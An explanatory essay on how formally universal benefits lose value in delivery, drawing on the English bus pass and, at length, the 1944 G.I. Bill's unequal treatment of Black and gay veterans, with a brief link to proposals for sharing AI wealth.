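# How universal benefits are distorted in delivery: the G.I. Bill and proposals to share AI wealth

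## What makes a benefit universal, and who can stop it reaching people?

A universal benefit is a payment or service that a law promises to everyone in a broad group. The G.I. Bill of 1944 offered schooling, home loans and unemployment pay to American veterans of the Second World War, without mentioning race. But staff at a local office could still turn away a veteran who met every condition in the law.

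A benefit is formally universal if the rule as written entitles everyone in the group, with no exclusion by race, income or place. The delivered benefit is what members of the group actually receive, which depends on both how many people get something and how much each of them gets. Proposals to share the wealth from artificial intelligence (AI) with a whole population would create a formally universal benefit, but the delivered benefit will depend on the intermediaries between the money and the public.

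Researchers usually measure a benefit's reach by its take-up, the share of eligible people who receive it. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) collects U.S. estimates that put take-up near 100 percent for Social Security (the public pension) and Medicare (health insurance for older people). The estimates were about two-thirds for food stamps and 30 to 60 percent for unemployment insurance.

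A benefit with high take-up can still be worth much more to some people than to others. England gives older and disabled people a pass for free off-peak travel on local buses anywhere in the country. The Department for Transport's *Concessionary Travel Statistics* (2025) reports 8.9 million passes in the year to March 2025. Holders made 191.0 bus journeys per pass in London, 73.6 in the other big metropolitan areas and 44.4 in the rest of England. Journeys are a rough measure of value, since some people prefer to drive. The records also include passes of people who have died or moved away, but these are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap between London and the rest of England. Car ownership might explain a good deal of it, though some people buy cars because their bus service is poor.

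### Six control points

A control point is a step between the promise of a benefit and its recipient where someone can reduce, delay, redirect or refuse it. Most programs' control points fall into six types: funding, eligibility, enrolment, payment, use and appeal. Even the bus pass, which is rarely controversial, has all six.

Whoever controls the funding sets the amount, and can reduce what is delivered without changing the rule. According to the Confederation of Passenger Transport (2025), the bus industry's trade body, English councils receive about £700 million a year from central government for a national bus travel scheme that had cost £877 million the year before. Councils have to cover the difference from their own budgets, even though the right to travel is national.

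Eligibility is the decision about who belongs to the group. A date of birth is enough to decide whether an older person qualifies, but disability takes judgement. Under the government's guidance, *Assessing eligibility of disabled people for concessionary bus travel*, a council outside London must give a bus pass to any resident who "appears to" that council to be elderly or disabled. Parliament wrote the categories of disability into law, and a council officer decides whether a person's bad hip falls within one of them.

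Enrolment puts an eligible person on the list. Thurrock Council's *Bus passes for older and disabled people* asks anyone applying at a library for one proof of age and two proofs of address. Most people have these, but someone who lodges with a relative and whose name is on no bill may not. A government that already pays someone a state pension knows their age, so it could in principle register them from existing records without an application, which is called automatic enrolment.

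Payment, or disbursement, means paying out the money or handing over the benefit, as distinct from raising or holding the money. It often runs through an intermediary, such as a bank, school or agency. Holders of free bus passes, for example, receive no cash. Councils pay the bus companies, and these payments make up 80 percent of what councils spend on the scheme. The legal principle is that a company should end up no better and no worse off than if the scheme did not exist, so somebody has to estimate the fares that passengers would have paid without free passes. In the pandemic the government suspended the "no better" half of the principle, and councils could go on paying at up to the old level even though free journeys had fallen by 66 percent in a year. An intermediary can thus keep receiving money for a benefit, for good reasons or bad, while people receive much less of the benefit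 itself.

Use concerns what the benefit can buy, and from whom. On weekdays the pass is valid from 9:30 in the morning to 11 at night. A holder travelling to a nine o'clock hospital appointment pays the fare unless the local council has chosen to lift the morning limit, as 65 of the 85 outside London have. Holders in a village with no bus cannot use the pass to pay for a taxi.

Appeal is the power to get a decision reversed. Under Westmorland & Furness Council's *Disabled person's bus pass guide*, a refused applicant has 28 days to write to the same council and ask it to reconsider, and may have to travel out of the county for an interview at their own expense. Applicants can also complain to the ombudsman who investigates councils, but the ombudsman's powers are limited. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Brighton & Hove City Council (25 022 457)*, a man had lost his claim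 after an assessor watched him walk. The ombudsman could examine how the council had decided, but could not question the outcome unless the council's process was at fault. Bus companies have a better route. Under the Department for Transport's *How bus operators can appeal concessionary fare scheme reimbursement levels*, a company that thinks its payment is too low can appeal to the Secretary of State over the amount itself.

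### Discretion and administrative burden

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose within the rules. In the classic account, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) used the title phrase for the work of teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and others who deal with citizens face to face and have wide discretion in doing so. They decide the "nature, amount, and quality" of what people get, and their separate decisions add up to the agency's policy, whatever the legislature intended.

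Lipsky attributes this mainly to workload rather than bad character. Many of these workers take the job because they want to help people, but their caseloads are too large for individual attention, so they use shortcuts to process people in bulk. Some shortcuts are fair, but at worst workers fall back on favouritism and stereotypes, and an office ends up consistently favouring some clients over others, against its own regulations and without anyone having ordered it. This hurts poor people most, because they cannot buy the service elsewhere.

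In Lipsky's account, politicians and senior administrators limit front-line workers' discretion by setting benefit levels and eligibility categories, so a gap in delivery may begin with those higher-level decisions. His theory covers only public employees. A bank officer who can refuse a government-backed loan is therefore not a street-level bureaucrat by his definition, but has much the same power over the applicant.

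Administrative burden is the difficulty applicants face in claiming a benefit, as distinct from the discretion officials exercise. Moynihan and colleagues divide it into learning costs (finding out that a program exists and whether one qualifies), compliance costs (forms, documents, renewals) and psychological costs (stigma, stress, the loss of control over one's affairs). Learning costs alone can be large. In surveys they cite, 43 percent of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American wage supplement paid through the tax system, had never heard of it. Reminders from the tax authority raised take-up by 41 percent among those who had not initially claimed the credit.

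The people who most need a benefit are often the least able to handle the administrative burden of claiming it. The book *Administrative Burden* (Herd and Moynihan, 2018) opens with the families of people killed on September 11, who had to apply for workers' compensation, life insurance and charitable help while grieving. *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) describes burdens as both a source and a consequence of inequality.

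Some paperwork is legitimate. Requiring two proofs of address helps to stop people from claiming a pass in a district where they don't live, and Moynihan and colleagues say that burdens often serve proper purposes. But they also argue that politicians can use burdens to change a policy without admitting it. For example, an opponent who lacks the votes to cut a program can make its forms longer. They followed Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people, under three Wisconsin governors and found that the paperwork grew or shrank in line with each governor's politics.

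### Capture

Capture means steering a program's money or decisions toward the interests of those who run or influence it. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry may want four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products, and fixed prices. Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

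Stigler's example of American limits on oil imports shows why captured money can be hard to spot. The limits cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, though refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Refiners preferred the limits because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery that opened. Voters cannot hold a referendum on each such rule, so they elect representatives with wide discretion, and a group with a great deal at stake in one rule has strong reason to cultivate those representatives.

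Stigler's sentence is too strong as a general law. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of his article, and Stigler conceded exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. The sentence is more useful as a reason to check what an industry asked for when a benefit passes through it. Stigler included universities and colleges in his list of groups with a talent for obtaining public money.

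An old presumption, going back to James Madison and the *Federalist Papers*, is that the smaller the government, the more easily its leading families run it for themselves. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000), in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, tested the logic with a mathematical model in which two parties compete for poor, middle-income and rich voters. Informed voters choose by policy, while uninformed voters respond to campaign spending, which only the rich fund. Each party then picks the policy that maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. A poor resident's weight is the share of the poor who are informed. A rich resident's weight is the share of the rich who are informed, plus a bonus equal to the fraction of the rich who fund the lobby, multiplied by the power of campaign money to win votes and by the party's chance of winning. If every voter were informed,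 the bonus would vanish and all residents would count equally.

In the model, local control can increase or reduce capture, depending on how unequal a district is. If districts differ in inequality and extra campaign spending brings diminishing returns, the national government is less captured than the most unequal districts and more captured than the most equal ones. Handing a program to local governments therefore makes capture worse in unequal places and milder in equal ones. This result is theoretical, and Bardhan and Mookherjee say that the answer in any real setting needs evidence.

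A benefit can fall short in delivery for many reasons other than capture, as the bus pass shows. An assessor may misjudge how far someone can walk, but honest errors like this should affect all kinds of applicants. A pass holder in a village without a bus can't use the pass locally because of a shortage of services. People in their early sixties wait longer for a pass than their elders did because the government tied the qualifying age to the State Pension age, which has since risen to 66. The government made that political choice openly, and voters can punish it. Even the pandemic payments to bus companies, which look much like capture in the accounts, came from a published, temporary rule change. Establishing capture requires showing who gained and how they influenced the decision.

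Some cases are hard to classify. A governor who quietly adds a burden as a technical fix is making a political choice, but one that voters have little chance to judge. A clerk who turns people away out of prejudice is abusing discretion, even if nobody profits. If the refusals also keep cheap labour available to the town's dominant employers, they amount to capture.

### How losses multiply

Modest losses at each step can add up to a large loss. Suppose a hypothetical benefit covers 1,000 people, and 80 percent of those who reach each of five steps (funding, eligibility, enrolment, payment and use) get through it. After the first step 800 people remain, then 640, 512, about 410 and finally about 328, or roughly 33 percent of the people the benefit covers.

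Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) made this kind of reasoning famous in *Implementation*, a study of a federal development program in Oakland, California. They multiplied the odds of one approval after another and arrived at the puzzle of why federal programs work at all. Alexander (1989) replied in *Improbable Implementation* that the result depended on the model's assumptions, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case.

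Multiplying the pass rates is valid only if the steps are independent, meaning that people who clear one step are no more likely than anyone else to clear the next. Often they are more likely. Suppose that the same 200 people, perhaps those without papers, would fail at every step. The first step stops all of them, the other four stop nobody, and 80 percent of the thousand get the benefit. If a different 200 would fail at each of the five steps, nobody gets it. Abolishing one step raises delivery from 33 to 41 percent when the steps are independent, but has no effect when the same people would fail at every step, because the remaining steps still stop them.

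An average pass rate also hides who is losing out. If half the group pass each of five steps 95 percent of the time and the other half 65 percent, the average at the first step is still 80 percent, but about 77 percent of the favoured half receive the benefit, compared with about 12 percent of the rest. A gap of 30 percentage points at each step makes the favoured half more than six times as likely to receive it.

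Appeal, the remaining control point, can increase the share of people who receive the benefit. If everyone refused in the original example could try once more at the same odds, 96 percent would pass each step and the program would reach about 82 percent. The odds are probably worse when the office that refused a claim also hears the appeal.

Different plans to share AI wealth can be controlled at different points. Under a windfall clause, an AI firm commits in advance to give away a set share of its profits if they become extremely large. Other plans rely on foundations attached to AI companies, public wealth funds (state-owned investment pools), gifts of shares to children's accounts, or payments to people in other countries.

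## Who decided which veterans got G.I. Bill benefits?

The Veterans Administration (VA), a federal agency, decided which veterans were eligible for the G.I. Bill. Depending on the benefit, a veteran then needed the agreement of a college, an employer, a state agency, a job office or a bank. Colleges, employers and banks were free to refuse, and in the South almost everyone making these decisions was white.

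The U.S. Congress set broad eligibility rules in the *Servicemen's Readjustment Act of 1944*, the G.I. Bill's formal name. A veteran needed at least ninety days of active service between 16 September 1940 and the end of the war, or an earlier release because of a disability from that service, and had to have been "discharged or released therefrom under conditions other than dishonorable". Eligibility did not depend on race, income or home state. For education benefits, the war also had to have interrupted the veteran's studies. Congress presumed this of anyone who had joined up at 25 or younger, and older veterans could still take a refresher course.

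| Benefit | Original terms |
|---|---|
| Education and training | Up to $500 per school year for tuition, fees and books, plus a living allowance of $50 a month ($75 with dependants). One year of study, plus extra time equal to the veteran's service, up to four years in all |
| Loan guarantee | A government guarantee of up to half of a loan for a home, farm or business, to a limit of $2,000. Interest of at most 4 percent, repayment within 20 years, and the first year's interest on the guaranteed part free |
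| Unemployment pay | $20 a week for up to 52 weeks |
| Job counselling | Help from a veterans' representative in each state's public employment service |

Veterans qualified for 24 weeks of unemployment pay after 90 days of service and four more weeks for each additional month, so they needed about ten months of service to get the full year.

### Whose agreement a veteran needed

A veteran who wanted to study could choose any course at any approved school in any state, provided that the school would "accept or retain him". A segregated university could therefore turn away a Black veteran without breaking the G.I. Bill, even if the VA was ready to pay his fees. The VA took its list of approved schools from an agency in each state, and Congress forbade federal officials to exercise "any supervision or control, whatsoever" over those agencies or the schools. The head of the VA could add schools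 that a state had left off, but could not make a school admit anyone.

Veterans who wanted on-the-job training also needed the agreement of an employer and usually of the state education department. Bolte and Harris (1947), in *Our Negro Veterans*, a pamphlet based on surveys by the Census Bureau and several civic groups, found that many southern departments assumed such training was for whites only. A senior official in the federal apprenticeship service told them that it was not the service's policy to approve programs that excluded people by race, but that it could not interfere with the right of employers and unions to hire whom they wished. In many areas white landowners directed the farm training. They had little reason to teach Black farmhands to run their own farms, because the landowners would lose cheap labour and gain competitors.

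VA staff also influenced what veterans studied. The Act allowed the Administrator to arrange educational and vocational guidance, and *Heroes Abroad, Forgotten at Home* (Poulson, 2023) reports that white VA officials directed Black veterans toward training for low-paid work as porters, tailors and dry cleaners. These veterans still received a benefit, so the VA recorded them as being in training and not as having been refused.

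The government guaranteed the loans but did not normally make them, so a veteran who had found a house also had to find a private lender willing to finance it. The VA, or an agency it chose, then checked that the payments were in proportion to the veteran's income, that the building was fit to live in and that an appraiser thought the price reasonable. For a farm or business loan, it also judged whether the applicant's "ability and experience" made success likely. That test put a sharecropper's son who had never managed a farm at a disadvantage, even if the examiner was fair.

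The Act did not require banks to lend or to explain a refusal. The guarantee reduced a bank's risk but did not remove it. The VA guaranteed half of a $4,000 loan but, because of the $2,000 limit, only a third of a $6,000 loan. A lender who believed that Black borrowers were bad risks, or that Black neighbours lowered the value of a house, could still refuse to lend to Black veterans. Bolte and Harris report that Black borrowers paid higher rates for most kinds of home finance, and that commercial lenders often used high rates to keep them out of white areas. Banks could not charge more than 4 percent on a guaranteed loan, which may have encouraged some to refuse Black veterans instead.

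For unemployment pay, Congress told the VA to work through the state agencies that already handled unemployment insurance. State staff would take, decide and pay the claims, and the federal government would reimburse the states. A claimant had to register with a public employment office, keep reporting to it, and accept "suitable" work. Refusing suitable work without good cause could stop the payments for up to five weeks, and repeated refusals could extend that by up to eight more weeks.

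State law determined what work was suitable, but Congress ruled out any job whose pay or conditions were substantially worse than usual for similar work in the locality. This offered little protection where the usual wage was very low. Bolte and Harris describe Georgia towns where Black veterans were offered $12 to $20 a week, often for unskilled work, although many had learned trades in the Army or in industry. A clerk had to decide whether a trained mechanic who turned down a porter's job at $15 a week had refused suitable work. Local employers had an interest in the decision because many of them paid less than the $20 a week a veteran could receive for not working.

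Clerks did not always rule in employers' favor, though. In the year after the war, about 15 percent of Black veterans were drawing unemployment pay at any one time, and Bolte and Harris thought the payments had saved many of them from having to return to menial jobs at $10 to $15 a week. Self-employed veterans did not have to meet the job office's conditions. If they earned less than $100 in a month, the VA paid them the difference directly.

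Staffing figures suggest that unfairness was not limited to the state offices. The United States Employment Service, which ran the job offices, was under federal control during the war and returned to the states only in November 1946. While it was still federal, it had no Black employees in seven southern states, though more than half of the job applicants there were Black. The VA had seven Black employees out of 1,700 in Atlanta and three out of 700 in Louisiana.

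Congress had also required that some federal posts go to local people. The veterans' representative in each state's employment service had to be a veteran who had lived in that state for at least two years, and so did the VA's representative in each state's unemployment agency. The rule no doubt helped to find people who knew the local job market, but it also meant that the people who were supposed to watch over state officials in Mississippi, for example, came from the same communities as those officials.

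Federal agencies kept few records by race. When Bolte and Harris asked why, officials replied that the law made no distinction between races. That was true, but with so few records, nobody in Washington could tell from the files whether a local office was treating Black and white applicants differently.

### How Congress wrote the bill

The American Legion, the leading veterans' organization, drafted the bill, and a former national commander, Harry Colmery, usually gets credit for the first version. President Franklin Roosevelt and many of his supporters had wanted programs that covered civilians as well. The Legion and Frank Hines, the head of the VA, wanted benefits only for veterans, with the VA in charge. Conservatives in Congress could support a generous scheme on those terms, because it did not commit them to a welfare state for everyone.

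The Senate approved the bill unanimously in March 1944. It then went to a House committee chaired by John Rankin, a Mississippi Democrat and committed segregationist. While discussing the education benefit, Rankin promised to go through the text line by line and remove "anything which might create any discord in the South or North". He also voiced fears about the Fair Employment Practices Committee, the federal body that investigated racial discrimination in war industries, as the Pittsburgh Press reported in *Legion, VFW defend 'G.I. Bill'* (1944).

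Rankin objected most strongly to unemployment pay. In public he complained about the cost, and three weeks later he was still refusing to bring out what he called a "half-baked measure", according to the same newspaper's *G.I. Bill faces delay* (1944). Senator Bennett Champ Clark of Missouri, a fellow Democrat, did not believe cost was the real reason. The Nation's *June 22, 1944* (2015), drawing on the magazine's wartime pages, recalls a speech in which Clark accused Rankin and his allies of being willing to withhold benefits from all the troops to keep unemployment insurance from Black troops.

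The House nevertheless passed its version by 387 votes to 0 on 18 May. The two chambers then had to agree on a single text, and the House's negotiators split three to three. Some accounts attribute the deadlock to unemployment pay, but Roads to the Great War (2021), a history blog, attributes it to a narrower dispute over whether the VA should supervise the veterans' employment service. Rankin held the proxy of an absent member, John Gibson of Georgia, and refused to cast it in favour of VA supervision. Legion officials searched for Gibson with the help of a radio station, the state police and a telephone operator who rang his house every fifteen minutes. Gibson reached Washington in time to break the tie, and Roosevelt signed the Act on 22 June.

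If that account is right, the deadlock was a dispute between two federal agencies, because the federal government was then running the employment service. The states still had an interest in the outcome. Congress told the federal agency running the service to carry out the Act "during the period of its administration", which suggests that members expected the job offices to leave federal control. Under the final text, the VA's Administrator chaired a three-member board that set policy for placing veterans in jobs, while the employment service kept the offices and their staff.

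### Did Congress mean to accommodate segregation?

The political scientist Ira Katznelson argued in *When Affirmative Action Was White* (2005) that the G.I. Bill was written "under Southern auspices" and "deliberately designed to accommodate Jim Crow", the South's system of legal segregation. SFUHS, a San Francisco high school, quotes the passage on its website. On this view, southern Democrats could accept a bill without racial exclusions because they knew who would carry it out.

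Poulson relies heavily on Katznelson but takes his argument further than the Act supports. He writes that soldiers could get approval only in "local state offices", and that most Black veterans never received their benefits. But the VA, a federal agency, decided who was eligible for every benefit except job placement. The second claim conflicts with a 1950 survey, cited by SFUHS, in which 75 percent of non-white veterans and 73 percent of white veterans had used the bill. Those figures are compatible with large differences in what each veteran received, and with Katznelson's argument about the Act's design.

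Other scholars put less weight on race in explaining the law. Kathleen Frydl's history of the bill describes a Legion determined to keep veterans' benefits separate from civilians', a goal it pursued long after 1944. This explains why the VA was in charge and why civilians got nothing, but not why the states had a role. Their role may have been ordinary American federalism. States already ran the public schools and the unemployment insurance system, millions of soldiers were about to come home, and building a second set of offices would have taken years.

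Suzanne Mettler, a political scientist who interviewed veterans and their families, emphasizes the bill's results and considers its education benefits a rare example of a relatively inclusive policy for its time. She has debated the point with Katznelson in print. Jacobin's *No, the GI Bill Did Not Make Racial Inequality Worse* (2023) draws on her interview with Celeste Torian, whose husband Gentry had fought in a Black infantry division and became a schoolteacher through the bill. "Every black we knew used the GI Bill," Torian said. The historians Glenn Altschuler and Stuart Blumin call for a "more dispassionate understanding" of the law than either its admirers or its critics have offered, according to History News Network's *Glenn C. Altschuler and Stuart M. Blumin*.

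These scholars are partly answering different questions. Mettler's interviews are good evidence of what the bill did for families like the Torians, but they cannot show what Rankin wanted in the spring of 1944. Unequal results don't prove a plan either, because the same officials would also have produced unequal results under a law written with no thought of race.

The legislative record shows that Rankin said openly that he was reading the bill with sectional "discord" in mind, and that another senior Democrat accused him of racial motives at the time. Congress wrote detailed limits on interest rates, fees and course lengths, but no rule against racial discrimination by the schools, lenders and agencies that would deliver the benefits. It also barred federal supervision of state education agencies, when every member knew that southern states ran separate and worse schools for Black students.

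Other parts of the record fit less well with a racial plan. The unemployment pay that Rankin resisted stayed in the Act. The Act also let the Administrator add schools to a state's list, which is odd for a law meant to give the states full control. No single motive can explain a vote of 387 to 0 that included northern members with Black constituents. The members who cared most about race had no need to say so in a hearing if the usual division of work between Washington and the states already gave them what they wanted.

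Katznelson's word "accommodate" is therefore easier to defend than "deliberately designed". Congress knew how southern officials would use their discretion and left it with them. It is much harder to show that anyone gave the states this role so that officials would use it that way, because a member who cared only about speed, or only about states' rights, could have voted for the same clauses.

### Blue discharges

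Discharge status was the only eligibility rule that required real judgement, and the decisive choices about it were made in Washington. The armed forces issued several kinds of discharge between honourable and dishonourable. The most common was the "undesirable" discharge, known as a blue discharge from the colour of its paper. A dishonourable discharge required a conviction by court-martial, but a blue discharge required only that three officers find that a soldier had "undesirable habits or traits of character". The officers did not have to follow rules of evidence, and the soldier had no right to a lawyer.

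Officers used the blue discharge to remove soldiers for drinking, drug use, bed-wetting, homosexuality and, in some units, protesting against racism. The Army issued almost 52,000 undesirable discharges between December 1941 and June 1945. Black soldiers received more than a fifth of the blue discharges, although Bolte and Harris put Black people at 7.7 percent of the armed forces. An officer who disliked a Black soldier's complaints could therefore put the soldier's benefits at risk before he applied to any bank or college.

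Congress had foreseen part of this problem. The Army and Navy wanted to restrict benefits to people discharged "under honorable conditions", and an admiral warned that paying men with undesirable discharges might damage morale. Members of Congress rejected the restriction. Edith Nourse Rogers, a congresswoman from Massachusetts, said that she would rather take the chance "so that all deserving men get their benefits". Rankin also said he was "for the most liberal terms", which is evidence against the view that he tried to keep Black veterans out at every step. A Senate committee wrote that the minor offences behind many blue discharges should not disqualify a veteran from benefits.

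The bill's final text excluded people with a dishonourable discharge and listed a few other bars, including desertion, a general court-martial sentence, and a conscientious objector's refusal to perform military duty. The VA treated the list as incomplete. It decided that the "conditions" of a blue discharge could be either honourable or dishonourable, and that its own staff would judge which. In October 1944 the VA ruled that any offence involving "moral turpitude" counted as dishonourable. It took the phrase from a 1924 law but dropped that law's requirement of a conviction.

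Some local VA offices were more generous than headquarters. They kept applying the older rule and paid veterans with blue discharges who had never been convicted of anything. Headquarters complained, and in April 1945 Hines overruled them, ordering that a discharge for homosexual "acts or tendencies" would generally bar a veteran from benefits. The military had discharged about 9,000 people on this ground during the war. Many more gay men and lesbians served undetected and used the bill, but they could lose their benefits if anyone found out.

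In January 1946, a special House committee accused the VA of exercising "something like court martial jurisdiction" over soldiers whom the Army had been unable or unwilling to court-martial. It recommended that the VA accept everyone whom Congress had not expressly excluded. In 1947 the Army replaced the blue discharge with a "general" discharge for soldiers it found merely unsuited to the work and an "undesirable" discharge for more serious cases. The general discharge carried full benefits. After a brief period of leniency, the military went back to giving undesirable discharges for homosexuality, and the VA continued to refuse benefits to those veterans.

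### What a refused veteran could do

Even veterans already receiving benefits could lose them. In 1944 the Navy gave a Florida sailor a blue discharge for consensual homosexual activity. He enrolled at the LaFrance School of Beauty Culture in Miami, and the VA paid the school $500 a year and gave him $50 a month. A Navy official who apparently knew about the discharge saw a Miami Herald article featuring him and wrote to the VA. VA headquarters then told its Bay Pines office that he was ineligible. The VA also demanded repayment from other veterans, including one it billed for $475.

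In the best-known individual refusal, a local VA office denied tuition to Sergeant Joseph Maddox, a Black veteran with a medical discharge who had won a place on a master's course at Harvard. The office refused him to "avoid setting a precedent", according to Rep. Moulton's office, which tells the story in support of a bill to compensate the families of Black veterans. Maddox went to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), and the VA in Washington eventually promised to help, but it is unclear whether he ever received the money. The details need some caution because they come from a politician's campaign for a bill and not from the VA's files. If the account is accurate, Maddox got that promise only because he knew to appeal above the local office and had the support of a national organization.

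A veteran's formal route of appeal depended on who had refused them benefits. Veterans with a bad discharge could ask a five-member board in the War or Navy Department to change it, unless a general court-martial had imposed it. The Army and Navy had opposed this provision, according to the American Legion's *The GI Bill*. Applicants had fifteen years to apply and could bring a lawyer or a representative of a veterans' organization. The NAACP's veterans' office used most of its resources to help Black veterans upgrade blue discharges.

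A veteran who was refused unemployment pay had a right to a hearing before an impartial tribunal of the state agency, then to a decision by the VA's representative in that state, and finally to review by the Administrator. Veterans could appeal other VA refusals to the VA's own Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Act provided no appeal against a bank that refused a loan or a college that refused admission. A veteran whom a counsellor had talked into the wrong course had no refusal to appeal.

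Veterans could not challenge the VA's decisions in court, because Congress had applied the administrative rules of a 1933 economy law to the G.I. Bill. Those rules made the Administrator's decisions final on questions of both law and fact. When the American Civil Liberties Union wrote to the VA in 1946 to argue that its policy on homosexual veterans was illegal, the agency repeated the policy. A judge might well have ruled that "other than dishonorable" covered a discharge that was not dishonorable, but no veteran could bring the question to court. Congress did not let courts review decisions on individual claims until 1988.

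Legal help was scarce too. *The Department of Veterans Affairs' Entitlement Complex* (Edwards, 2014) traces the restrictions on veterans' lawyers to the Civil War, and Congress kept a limit on their fees when it created the VA in 1930. The limit was still $10 when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Walters v. National Association of Radiation Survivors* (1985). That case concerned disability and death claims, and it is less clear how the limit applied to disputes over tuition or loan guarantees. Few lawyers would take on a federal agency for $10, so veterans relied on volunteers, veterans' organizations and politicians. One man had already earned his degree on the G.I. Bill when the VA discovered the reason for his discharge, demanded repayment and threatened him with prison. He escaped the debt because a New York charity persuaded a U.S. senator to intervene.

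## How unequal was what veterans received?

Black veterans used most G.I. Bill benefits at least as often as white veterans, but the benefits were worth less to them. The gap was widest in the South. Estimates of its overall size vary greatly, partly because some are based on dollars spent and others on how much veterans gained from that spending.

### How many veterans took part

A 1950 VA survey found that 49 percent of non-white veterans and 43 percent of white veterans had used the education and training benefit. Non-white veterans were also more likely to have used unemployment and self-employment pay (61 percent versus 52 percent), but less likely to have used loan guarantees (5 percent versus 13 percent). *Quantifying racial discrimination in the 1944 G.I. bill* (Eden, 2023) compares these figures with a 1979 survey that gives similar rates for education, 46 percent for Black veterans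 and 39 percent for white veterans.

The 1979 survey reached only 309 Black veterans, so their true rate could have been anywhere from about 41 to 52 percent. The surveys also had no question about refusals, which is a bigger problem because the data cannot distinguish veterans whom the local office turned away from those who never wanted the benefit.

Mettler uses these participation rates to argue, against Katznelson, that the bill let Black veterans benefit at similar rates to white veterans despite segregation. She also found that Black men who had used the education benefits later took a more active part in politics, including the civil rights movement. Some of them might have done so anyway, since people who sign up for classes may also be more likely to join campaigns. Katznelson replies that Black veterans had far fewer ways to use the benefits they were owed. Much of the disagreement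 is about whether training below college level should count.

### College

In the 1979 survey, 17 percent of white veterans and 11 percent of Black veterans had used the bill for college. Hewitt, in *The Battle at Home*, gives a wider gap of 28 percent to 12 percent for men born between 1923 and 1928, who were still young enough for college when they left the services.

Veterans differed from other men before they joined up, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the G.I. Bill. The armed forces rejected many men who could not read well. Low scores on a reading and writing test accounted for about a third of Black deferments in 1944 and 8 percent of white ones. Veterans would therefore have had more schooling than non-veterans even without the bill.

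Turner and Bound (2002), in *Closing the Gap or Widening the Divide*, got around this problem by using dates of birth. Men born in 1924 were very likely to serve in the war, while those born in late 1928 were usually too young, though both groups had otherwise grown up in much the same conditions. Using a 3 percent sample of the 1970 census, Turner and Bound calculated the average schooling of men born in each quarter of each year and adjusted for the steady rise in schooling over time. They attributed any remaining difference between the groups to military service and the benefits that came with it.

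The last step is a division. Suppose that service was 40 percentage points more common in one group than in another, and that the first group had 0.06 more years of college than the trend predicts. The effect per additional veteran is 0.06 divided by 0.4, or 0.15 years. The actual results for men born from 1923 to 1928 were as follows, with standard errors in brackets. (The true value probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.)

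| Group | Extra years of college | Extra share completing college |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.14 (0.04) | 3.5 points (0.9) |
| Black men born outside the South | 0.30 (0.15) | 5.8 points (2.6) |
| Black men born in the South | −0.06 (0.16) | 0.4 points (3.3) |

Black men born outside the South gained at least as much as white men, but Black men born in the South gained nothing measurable. White men born in the South did about as well as other white men, so the region's economy cannot fully explain the difference among Black men.

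With so few birth years, a difference this large between the two groups of Black men would arise by chance about one time in ten. When Turner and Bound added men born up to 1932, the estimates became 0.41 years outside the South and 0.01 years in it, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

The method cannot separate the effect of the benefits from that of military service itself, which may have changed men's plans in other ways. Many of the younger men also later served in Korea and received their own G.I. Bill, which makes the comparison group look better educated. Adjusting for this raises the estimated gains for Black men to about 0.42 years outside the South and 0.04 years in the South. NBER's summary for general readers, *The G.I. Bill, World War II, and the Education of Black Americans* (2002), reports a gain of 0.3 years for white men, about double the figure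 in the paper's main results.

### The shortage of places at Black colleges

Black students in the South could choose from about 100 colleges. In 1945, 45 percent of the Black colleges in one survey had fewer than 250 students, and none offered a doctorate or an accredited engineering course. White institutions accounted for 92 percent of spending on higher education in the region.

These colleges could not take all the veterans who applied. Turner and Bound cite an estimate that they turned away 20,000 Black veterans, and Hewitt gives a range of 20,000 to 50,000. In a survey of 21 southern Black colleges, 55 percent of veteran applicants were turned away for lack of space, compared with about 28 percent at all American colleges. Housing was part of the problem. At the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, about a quarter of the veterans were married, but the college had too few family homes and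 little housing was available nearby.

Therefore, even if a fair VA counsellor in Alabama had approved every Black applicant for college, many would still have had no college place. The counsellor had no power to build dormitories or open the University of Alabama to Black students. State legislatures could have done both, but in 1952 five southern states still barred Black students from all their white public universities.

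Black colleges were able to expand somewhat. A federal program gave them a disproportionately large share of surplus war buildings, which by one estimate added a quarter to their physical space. Their enrolment grew from 58,842 in 1946 to 74,173 in 1947, when veterans made up 35 percent of their students. Black veterans in the South could have used their benefits at northern colleges, but they would have had to find out about those colleges, move far from home and risk discrimination there too.

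The newest study, *Blindly Discriminating* (Althoff and Szerman, 2026), disputes how much the shortage mattered. It compares men born just before and just after the middle of 1927, when the chance of wartime service dropped sharply. Among white men who became veterans because they were born before the cutoff, college completion rose by 9.5 percentage points, from a base of 9 percent. Black men showed no gain in college completion, but their completion of vocational training rose by 36 points, from a base of 28 percent.

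Althoff and Szerman then compared parts of the South with many Black colleges nearby to parts with few. Black veterans gained no more where there were many, which suggests that a shortage of colleges did not hold them back. Althoff and Szerman conclude that VA counsellors steered Black veterans away from college.

This suggests that the shortage wasn't the full explanation, but doesn't prove it. A nearby college could help a veteran only if it had a free place, and more than half of veteran applicants were being turned away. The evidence for steering comes mainly from interviews, investigators' reports and other written records. They clearly show that steering happened, but not how many veterans would otherwise have gone to college.

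The estimates for Black men are also imprecise. The 36-point estimate has a standard error of nearly 15 points, so the true effect could be under 10 points or over 60. The same comparison shows a 30-point rise in the share of Black veterans who had not finished high school. Althoff and Szerman attribute this to war factories, which drew teenagers out of school. If that is right, men on either side of the line differed in more than their access to benefits, and some of the older Black men may have missed college because they had left school for a factory job. Early school-leaving rose less among white men, who still gained at the college level.

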